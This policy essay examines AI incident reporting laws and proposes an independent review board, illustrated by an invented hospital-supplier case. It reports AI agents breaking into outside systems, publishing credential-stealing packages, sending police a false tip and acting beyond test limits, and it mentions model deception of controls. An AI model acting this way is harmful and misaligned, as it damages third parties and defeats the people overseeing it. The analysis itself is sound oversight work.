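Other developers face the same problem. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Their complaint, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), relies partly on press coverage of incidents, some of which the companies had reported themselves. This gives lawyers good reason to recommend that companies publish less about future incidents.

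But silence is also risky. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret. Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI withheld information, so publishing all 80 incidents would have weakened the claim that it misled the public. California's investigation also did not stop the rest of the industry from disclosing incidents. Anthropic published its report on unintended actions by Claude nine days after Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI.

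The suit therefore creates opposing incentives. The deception claims give a company reason to tell the public more, while the unsafe-testing claims can turn each disclosure into evidence against it. California should not have to drop the unsafe-testing claims, since a company could then escape responsibility for a reckless test by disclosing it. The state could reduce the conflict by announcing a discount for disclosed incidents. For example, it could seek a lower penalty for the 27 incidents OpenAI made public and the full amount for the 53 or more it did not. NASA's scheme offers pilots a similar trade, and the discount would cost the state very little at $2,500 a violation.

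It is too early to know how companies will react. If they publish fewer incidents next year, they may have become more secretive, or their tests may have become safer. Outsiders could tell which only by comparing companies' internal records with the incidents those companies publish.

### What the law requires after an AI incident

Three sets of rules already apply or soon will. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover the developers of the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act has one rule for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, fills in the details of the second rule.

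| Law | Deadline | In force | Who receives reports or investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports. The attorney general can investigate under general laws and sue. |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers. The attorney general can sue. |
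| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days, 10 if someone has died, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, from December 2027 | National regulators |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | "Without undue delay". The code sets 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach. | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model |

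Article 73's reporting duty was due to start in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty covers little.

What triggers a report matters more than the deadline. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
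- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York replaced its own definition with California's in its 2026 amendments, as Sidhu and colleagues note. Only the deception clause applies before anyone gets hurt. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that a developer cannot judge with confidence whether a deception has raised catastrophic risk. Agents can therefore break into another company's systems without clearly triggering a report.

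SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models below that threshold. LawAI recommends applying the duty to developers rather than to individual models, so that it covers any model a company builds.

The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would leave out most hacking. The European Commission therefore includes serious cybersecurity breaches in its guidelines, and the code of practice includes them too, but neither document is legally binding. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a model that the developer uses only internally. In the Hugging Face case, one of the models involved went on public sale during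 the incident, which gave the EU a clearer claim that the duty applied.

OpenAI reported that incident to the AI Office. According to LawAI, it did not report one in May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI may have had a sound legal reason, but a reporting duty that covers only one of these incidents is hard to explain to the people who run RubyGems.

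None of these laws gives a company or its employees the kind of immunity that NASA's scheme offers. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, which keeps them from journalists. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that officials may still share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, so the exemption does not keep them from prosecutors. Under the EU's code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a regulator may still act on the facts in it.

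LawAI suggests that the EU could protect companies from sanctions if they report incidents, as aviation rules do for individuals. It also suggests a milder version, in which the AI Office would presume that any company that reports all its incidents acted in good faith. The milder version seems better because it rewards complete reporting and still allows penalties for recklessness.

### A duty to report without a power to investigate

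Under California's SB 53, a developer that reports an incident has to give only the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. The law does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack in two accurate sentences, the office would have had little power to find out more.

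The state also cannot easily discover that a report is missing. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stricter AI rules, warned that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that an earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million for catastrophic incidents. A large developer could easily pay either amount, so the chance of detection matters more than the size of the penalty.

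Bonta had to rely on general consumer protection and nuisance law to pursue OpenAI. A lawsuit is a poor substitute for an incident investigation because the plaintiff has to prove that the company broke the law. An investigator would also want to know why an engineer thought the June run could continue, even if nothing illegal happened. The company's lawyers will also prepare every witness for a trial, whereas the Danish and English schemes try to get people to speak candidly.

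California may fill the gap. According to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom signed a law in September to certify independent organisations to review AI models. The order also directs officials to recommend changes to the reporting rules. LawAI wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to compel records and testimony, bring in outside experts to examine the models, order the developer to answer specific questions, and publish what it finds. It also wants the office to warn other developers that have the same weakness, which SB 53 does not allow. The lack of such a warning led to a 1974 plane crash near Dulles airport that killed 92 people.

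These powers would be of little use if the evidence had disappeared. Under Article 73, a company must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation. LawAI proposes that California require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years. Ezell and colleagues say developers should keep logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, information about the tools the agent used, and access to the system. That access should include a working copy of the model, because the main model was unavailable in the Hugging Face investigation.

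The EU has the opposite problem from California. Its AI Office can demand documents and examine models, but it may not learn of an incident that the company thinks falls outside the definition of a reportable one. Regulators need both a broad duty on companies to report and the power to follow up, and so far neither California nor the EU clearly has both.

### Told months later

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little time, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and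 reporting it "unacceptable".

Such delays can happen because the company doesn't notice what its agent did, or because it notices and waits. The affected organisation can't tell which happened unless the company publishes the dates when the agent acted and when the company found out, so every incident report should include both. A wait of two months after discovery would be hard to excuse. Slow detection can be an honest failure, but a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look harder. LawAI therefore wants the law to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

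Shorter deadlines in these laws would not have solved the problem for Australia or Philadelphia. Nobody died or was hurt in either case, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. Even when SB 53 does require one, the report goes to California's emergency office, not to the victim. Data breach laws may require a company to notify people whose personal information has leaked, but a false tip to the police is not a data breach.

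A separate duty to tell the affected organisation would be simple to write. It could apply whenever a developer learns that its agent has entered, altered or deceived somebody else's system without permission, whether or not harm resulted. The notice would need only the times, the accounts or addresses the agent used, and what it touched, so that the organisation could search its own records. It would not need to explain the cause. A deadline of a few days seems reasonable, since Anthropic gave this kind of notice in three days in July.

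## A review procedure for AI incidents, worked through on an example

The table applies the six questions to all eight cases. The Federal Reserve's row covers its first review of Silicon Valley Bank, and the cyber board's row covers its Microsoft review.

| Review | Who appointed the reviewers? | Who set the scope? | Who controlled the evidence? | Who could edit the report? | What protected witnesses? | Who had to answer? |
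|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | The president, with the Senate's consent | The board | The board, though the FAA gave incomplete answers | Board members, voting in public | Little. Damages suits may not use the report but may use the facts behind it | The transport secretary, within 90 days |
| Columbia board | NASA's head chose the chair, who added outsiders | A NASA charter, rewritten after Congress objected | NASA held most of it. The board ran its own tests | The board | Confidentiality, except for crimes and wilful negligence | NASA, which was supposed to meet 15 conditions before flying again |
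| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | Party leaders in Congress | Congress | Banks and regulators, subject to subpoena | The majority | Little. It had to refer possible lawbreakers to prosecutors | Nobody |
| Federal Reserve | The official in charge of supervision | The same official | Fed staff, who published many documents | The same official | Unclear | The Fed itself |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | The Department of Homeland Security | The same department | Companies, which volunteered it | The board | Little | Microsoft, but the board closed before it could check |
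| Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | A promise of blamelessness | Anthropic |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI invited them | OpenAI | OpenAI | The reviewers, but OpenAI could remove non-public material | Unclear | Nobody, since remedies were out of scope |
| AISI | AISI | AISI | AISI | AISI | Nothing announced | AISI |

### Which reviews people believed

Readers mostly accepted the accounts by the transportation board, the Columbia board and the Cyber Safety Review Board. The crisis commission's members did not agree on their account. Readers accepted some findings of the other four reviews and doubted or disputed the rest.

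Formal independence explains less of a review's credibility than one might expect. NASA's head picked the Columbia board's chair, while the crisis commission could not include anyone who worked for the agencies it judged. Whether outsiders could check the evidence seems to have mattered more. The Columbia board fired foam at a wing, the NTSB published 19,000 pages, and the State Department had its own logs of the Microsoft intrusion.

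People also seem more willing to believe a finding that hurts whoever ordered the review. Every later reviewer confirmed the Fed's admission that its supervisors were slow, but the Fed's claim that a former vice chair's policies were partly to blame is still disputed. Anthropic's first explanation, which was favorable to Anthropic, held up for six weeks.

This judgement is based on eight cases, and nobody surveyed the readers. The crisis commission had a much harder question to answer than the Columbia board, and that alone may explain the difference between them. People can also believe a wrong review, as many believed Anthropic's first account.

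### What others have proposed

In September, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts wanted a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. Several bills in Congress would instead create a smaller office that receives reports.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would give developers of the most capable models seven days to report dangerous behaviour or security breaches to the Commerce Department. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the worst cases within 48 hours, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Failing to report could cost up to $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as another violation, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*.

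The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Three of the four triggers for a report require no harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. One of those three is loss of control of a model, which might cover any escape from a test environment. But the office that receives the reports could not demand documents, and the bill gives it no money.

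Senator Markey's proposed board would have investigators. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the think tank GovAI, also calls for independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, and that the EU does not require outside investigations. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the EU requires providers to investigate their own incidents but does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report their findings.

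| Question | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | Markey's board | GovAI's brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | Nobody. Developers report on themselves | Nobody. Developers report on themselves | The president and the Senate | Serious cases go to independent investigators |
| Who sets the scope? | Commerce decides which models the law covers | The bill, through four triggers | The bill, which covers mainly attacks on federal systems or critical infrastructure | The law, which should include near misses, training and internal use |
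| Who controls the evidence? | The developer | The developer | The board, by subpoena | The developer, which must keep a specified set of data |
| Who can edit the report? | The developer writes it | The developer writes it | The board | Not among its seven recommendations |
| What protects witnesses? | Reports stay out of public view | A confidential channel, but no protection from dismissal | The board assigns no legal fault | Trial safe harbours for early, candid reports |
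| Who must answer? | Commerce may use reports to respond to risks | Commerce may suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent | No single regulator | Developers must plan fixes, with follow-up checks |

The rival House bill would put its board inside CISA.

Academic proposals differ on whether to separate the investigator from the regulator. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers decide beforehand which events count as incidents and report them to one government agency, which would contain each incident and then strengthen defences. This is quick, but the agency would judge its own response. *Beyond Training* (2026) proposes separating operators, regulators and investigators, as in aviation, arguing that otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The Fed's dispute over Silicon Valley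 Bank supports this view.

The US government has so far relied on advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for developers and testers, including collecting evidence and strengthening containment before agents run again. The advice also calls for root-cause analysis and after-action reports, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). Because the practices are voluntary, companies still decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta complain in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

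### Reasons not to build one

A new board would not cost a great deal. The NTSB's budget request works out to about $326,000 per employee, so a 40-person AI board would cost about $13 million a year.

Finding 40 people who know enough would be harder. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to investigate AI incidents rigorously. But ordinary auditors can find out who approved a test, and experts on loan can help with the model.

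Developers worry about trade secrets. Security should concern everyone, because a board that collected dangerous models and unredacted transcripts would be an attractive target for spies. The board should therefore work on the developer's premises and leave the models there.

The best objection is that existing agencies are already investigating. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and attorneys general in several states. Many of these bodies can issue subpoenas. But most of them are looking for broken laws, and none is responsible for publishing one agreed account of what happened. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that any inquiry into how "rogue" agents behaved, rather than what managers decided, may end up helping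 the company defend itself.

A board that questions developers would also be of little use when there is no developer to question. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites researchers in Toronto who showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The procedure below assumes a known developer with records.

### An invented incident

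Suppose a country has a five-member investigation board with 40 staff and no power to make rules. Everything that follows is made up, including the numbers.

A developer wants to test an agent that manages stock. The country's AI regulator approves the test on condition that the agent uses only a copy of a hospital supplier's ordering system. The copy is still connected to the real system. At 2:10 am on March 9 the agent, which has a target for cutting costs, starts cancelling real orders. Warehouse staff notice at 6:40, and the developer stops the agent at 7:25, after 31,000 cancellations. Fourteen hospitals postpone 46 operations, but nobody is hurt.

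### The first week

The law makes the developer and the regulator freeze their records as soon as either learns of the incident. They must keep:

- the agent's transcripts, including its written reasoning, and the logs of any monitors
- the exact version of the model, in working order, with its settings, the software around it and a record of recent changes
- the state of the tools the agent used, before and after
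- emails, chat messages, risk assessments and the approval file

Ezell and colleagues recommend most of the technical items, and Sidhu and colleagues recommend the organisational ones. The Hugging Face investigation showed the need for a working model. Each organisation also sends the board a digital fingerprint of every file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The supplier hands over its own database logs, which the developer never controlled.

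The freeze has to be automatic. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so a reviewer who arrived after six weeks might have found nothing. NASA froze its records on the day it lost the space shuttle Columbia. In this case the freeze takes up some storage, delays repairs by half a day and adds the expense of guarding a model that has done damage.

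For the first week the developer investigates itself, because nobody else can move as fast. It halts similar tests, tells the supplier that morning what the agent touched, and publishes the basic facts on March 15. It does not explain why the agent acted as it did or praise its own safety practices. Anthropic's first report included such an explanation, and AISI's included such praise. Because of this restraint, the developer can't answer the headlines for a week.

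The board later checks the developer's statement against the frozen records and prints the result:

| What the developer wrote on March 15 | What the board found |
|---|---|
| The agent cancelled about 31,000 orders. | Correct. |
| It was in the real system for 5 hours and 15 minutes. | It changed orders for that long, but had been reading the real system for nine hours before. |
| The supplier's call was the first warning. | Wrong. A monitor raised an alert at 3:05 am, and the on-call engineer closed it. |
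| No other test was affected. | The developer had searched only one week of tests. A wider search found a near miss in January. |

### When the case leaves the developer and the regulator

Fixed thresholds, written before any incident, decide who reviews it:

| What happened | Who reviews it |
|---|---|
| Near miss: a safeguard stopped the agent before it broke a limit | The developer, which sends the board a short record |
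| Internal incident: the agent broke a limit but affected nobody outside | The developer. The board checks one review in ten, chosen at random |
| External incident: the agent entered, changed or deceived an outside system or person without permission | The board |
| The agent falsified records of what it did | The board |
| The agent broke a limit in a test that an overseer had run or approved | The board |

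NIST, NSA and CISA similarly distinguish near misses from "control incidents", which count as incidents whether or not they affect anyone outside. They have left a severity scoring system to future work.

These thresholds are automatic, like the $50 million trigger for inspector general reviews, but none depends on deaths or financial losses, so they also cover incidents that cause neither, such as AISI's.

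A low threshold brings the board more cases. In 2026 it would have received the Hugging Face attack, AISI's test, Claude's break-ins, the Australian health portal and the false tip to Philadelphia's police. Another case would have been the 20 incomplete visa applications that, according to Hoefer, an Anthropic model filed on a live State Department website when the practice form would not load. The board must be able to decline a case and publish its reasons. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. In this procedure, the board treats repeats within a year as one case, so that a developer can't split a serious problem into small ones.

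The supplier's case meets two of the thresholds, so it goes to the board on the first day, and nobody at the developer or the regulator has a say in the referral.

### Who steps aside and where the account starts

One board member ran the developer's testing team until 18 months ago, and another helped write the regulator's approval rules. Both withdraw, and the board publishes their reasons, which the Department of Homeland Security declined to do for the officials who left the Microsoft review. Two substitutes from a list drawn up in advance replace them. Engineers from rival developers give evidence but do not vote. The board loses the two members who know most about such tests, and the substitutes need two weeks to catch up.

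A rule also fixes the start date. The review begins at the earliest of three events: the approval, the last change to a safeguard that should have prevented the incident, and the first written warning. It ends when the damaged system works again and everyone affected knows what happened. In this case the dates are:

- September 14: the regulator stopped inspecting test set-ups and began accepting a signed form instead.
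- November 3: an engineer at the developer warned in a chat message that some test copies still had live connections.
- February 16: the regulator approved the test.

The review therefore starts on September 14. If the regulator and the developer had negotiated the date, the regulator would have preferred March 9, and the developer would have been happy with any date after November 3. OpenAI's choice of June 26 for the Hugging Face investigation shows why the organisation under review should not choose the date.

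Starting the timeline early adds about a month of work and risks the sprawl that hurt the crisis commission. To limit that risk, the board follows the Columbia board and includes an earlier event only if it helps explain the cancelled orders, so it leaves out the regulator's conference budget.

### Interviews and tests

The board interviews 23 people without their managers in the room, a precaution the NTSB had to take with FAA staff. The law protects what the interviewees say but not the records they discuss, as in England's health investigations.

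The on-call engineer explains that 41 similar alerts that week had all been false. The board confirms this from the alert log, so it criticises the monitor rather than the engineer. An official at the regulator recalls asking for an inspection of this test and being turned down by a manager. There is no record of the conversation. The board reports the request without naming anyone, and notes that the only evidence for it is testimony. The board also sends the approval file to a panel that is not told the outcome.

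Protection has a price. The 46 patients can't read the interviews, and somebody who was merely careless may escape discipline.

To test whether it has all the transcripts, the board copies a method from the Hugging Face investigation. It picks 100 cancelled orders at random from the supplier's logs and tries to trace each to an action by the agent. It traces 94. The other six lead the developer to find, within a day, a second run it had overlooked. The check takes two people two days.

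The board then reruns the model on the developer's premises, as Anthropic and AISI did after their own incidents. With the original instructions, the agent cancels orders in 33 of 50 reruns. When a sentence is added telling it to stop if it reaches a real system, it cancels orders in 6 of 50. The missing instruction and the live connection therefore both mattered. Reruns and AI help with reading the transcripts are expensive. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits.

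### The facts first, then the findings

On May 24, the board publishes a factual record with the timeline, the alert log, the approval file and extracts from the transcripts. The developer, regulator and supplier have already had ten days to correct errors. The record contains no conclusions about the cause, which is also the NTSB's practice. Lawyers for the hospitals can use it immediately, and Hoefer is right that a candid account of what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety engineer. That is a drawback, but without the record nobody could check the board's work.

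The board sends its draft findings to the developer and the regulator in July, and prints their comments beside the final text. The board wrote in the draft that "the developer knew" about live connections from November. The developer replies that one engineer knew. The board changes the sentence to say that an engineer warned the team that built the copies, and leaves the old wording visible. The regulator argues that budget cuts left it no choice about inspections. The board keeps its criticism, because the regulator still had money for some inspections and made none.

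The practice of printing the comments comes from the Fed's inspector general, and the GAO's softened finding on SolarWinds shows why it is needed. It takes a month and makes the report longer.

The final report also counts the requested cuts by type:

| Type of material | Cuts requested | Cuts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and network addresses | 14 | 14 |
| Patients' details | 9 | 9 |
| Methods that would help an attacker | 6 | 5 |
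| How the developer trained the model | 11 | 4 |
| Material that embarrassed somebody | 3 | 0 |

The board marks each of the 32 cuts in the text and states whether any affects a conclusion. This goes a little further than the statement METR and Redwood made about OpenAI's cuts, because the board decides what to cut, whereas OpenAI could insist on its cuts. The work needs a lawyer and a security specialist for about three weeks. But an attacker can infer from a marked cut that there was something worth hiding.

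### Closing the recommendations

The board publishes its report on September 9, six months after the incident. Recipients have 90 days to reply in public, the same rule the transport secretary follows in replying to NTSB recommendations. The board issued one urgent recommendation earlier, in April.

| Recommendation | To | Reply | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove before each test that the copy has no live connection | The developer | Accepted on May 4 | June 18, after an outside tester had checked 12 set-ups |
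| Require developers to tell affected organisations within three days | The regulator | Accepted on November 20 | January 15 |
| Keep an offline copy of hospital orders | The supplier | Accepted on December 20, 12 days late | March 2 |
| Inspect every test that involves a health supplier | The regulator | Refused on December 8 for lack of staff, with an offer to inspect one in four | The following July, after parliament paid for two more inspectors |

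The regulator does not let the developer resume such tests until the board closes the first recommendation, so the developer loses three months of testing. The Columbia board also set conditions for resuming flights, but NASA itself decided when to fly. It launched in 2005 although the task group checking its work had found that NASA had not fully met three of the 15 conditions.

The board decides when a recommendation is closed, because recipients tend to think they have done enough. After the Washington collision, leaders of a House committee maintained that their bill effectively addressed all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations, TTNews (2026) reported. The NTSB disagreed and released a side-by-side comparison of the proposals. The regulator's refusal is not necessarily a failure, because the regulator gave the cost of inspections and parliament could then decide whether to fund them.

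The whole review occupies an average of four people for six months. At the NTSB's cost per employee, that comes to about $650,000, or roughly $1 million with computing. Ten such reviews a year would occupy half the board's staff, leaving the rest for follow-up, random checks and administration.

### Without new legal powers

A testing institute such as AISI, or a regulator with no hope of a new law, can get a good part of this by contract. It needs to sign before anything goes wrong, when neither side knows which of them will look bad. The agreement between the overseer and the developer could contain these terms:

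- Both sides name an outside reviewer in advance. Someone who has never approved one of the tests makes the choice.
- The thresholds, the record freeze and the rule for the start date apply automatically, and they cover the overseer as well as the developer.
- The reviewer can interview staff at both organisations, which promise not to punish honest answers.
- The reviewer publishes the whole report, with marked cuts only for real secrets.
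- The reviewer also publishes a list of every request that either side refused.
- Each side replies to recommendations within 90 days.

NIST, NSA and CISA already advise developers to work with independent outside auditors and evaluators. A regulator that approves tests could make signing the agreement a condition of approval, if its existing powers allow it. AISI depends on companies' goodwill, so its first step is to bind itself. It could promise, without needing any company's agreement, that an outsider will read its emails and approval files after the next incident.

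The agreement requires a few weeks of lawyers' time and a retainer for the reviewer. It is much weaker than a law, though. The reviewer can't compel anyone to talk, and a promise not to punish staff doesn't keep their words out of court. A company can also break the contract or decline to renew it. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

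The list of refusals is the best answer to this. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Britain has no mechanism that requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to give AISI early access to a model. With the list, a company that refused a reviewer's request would at least have to do so publicly, and a legislature that saw the same request refused several times would know which power to create.
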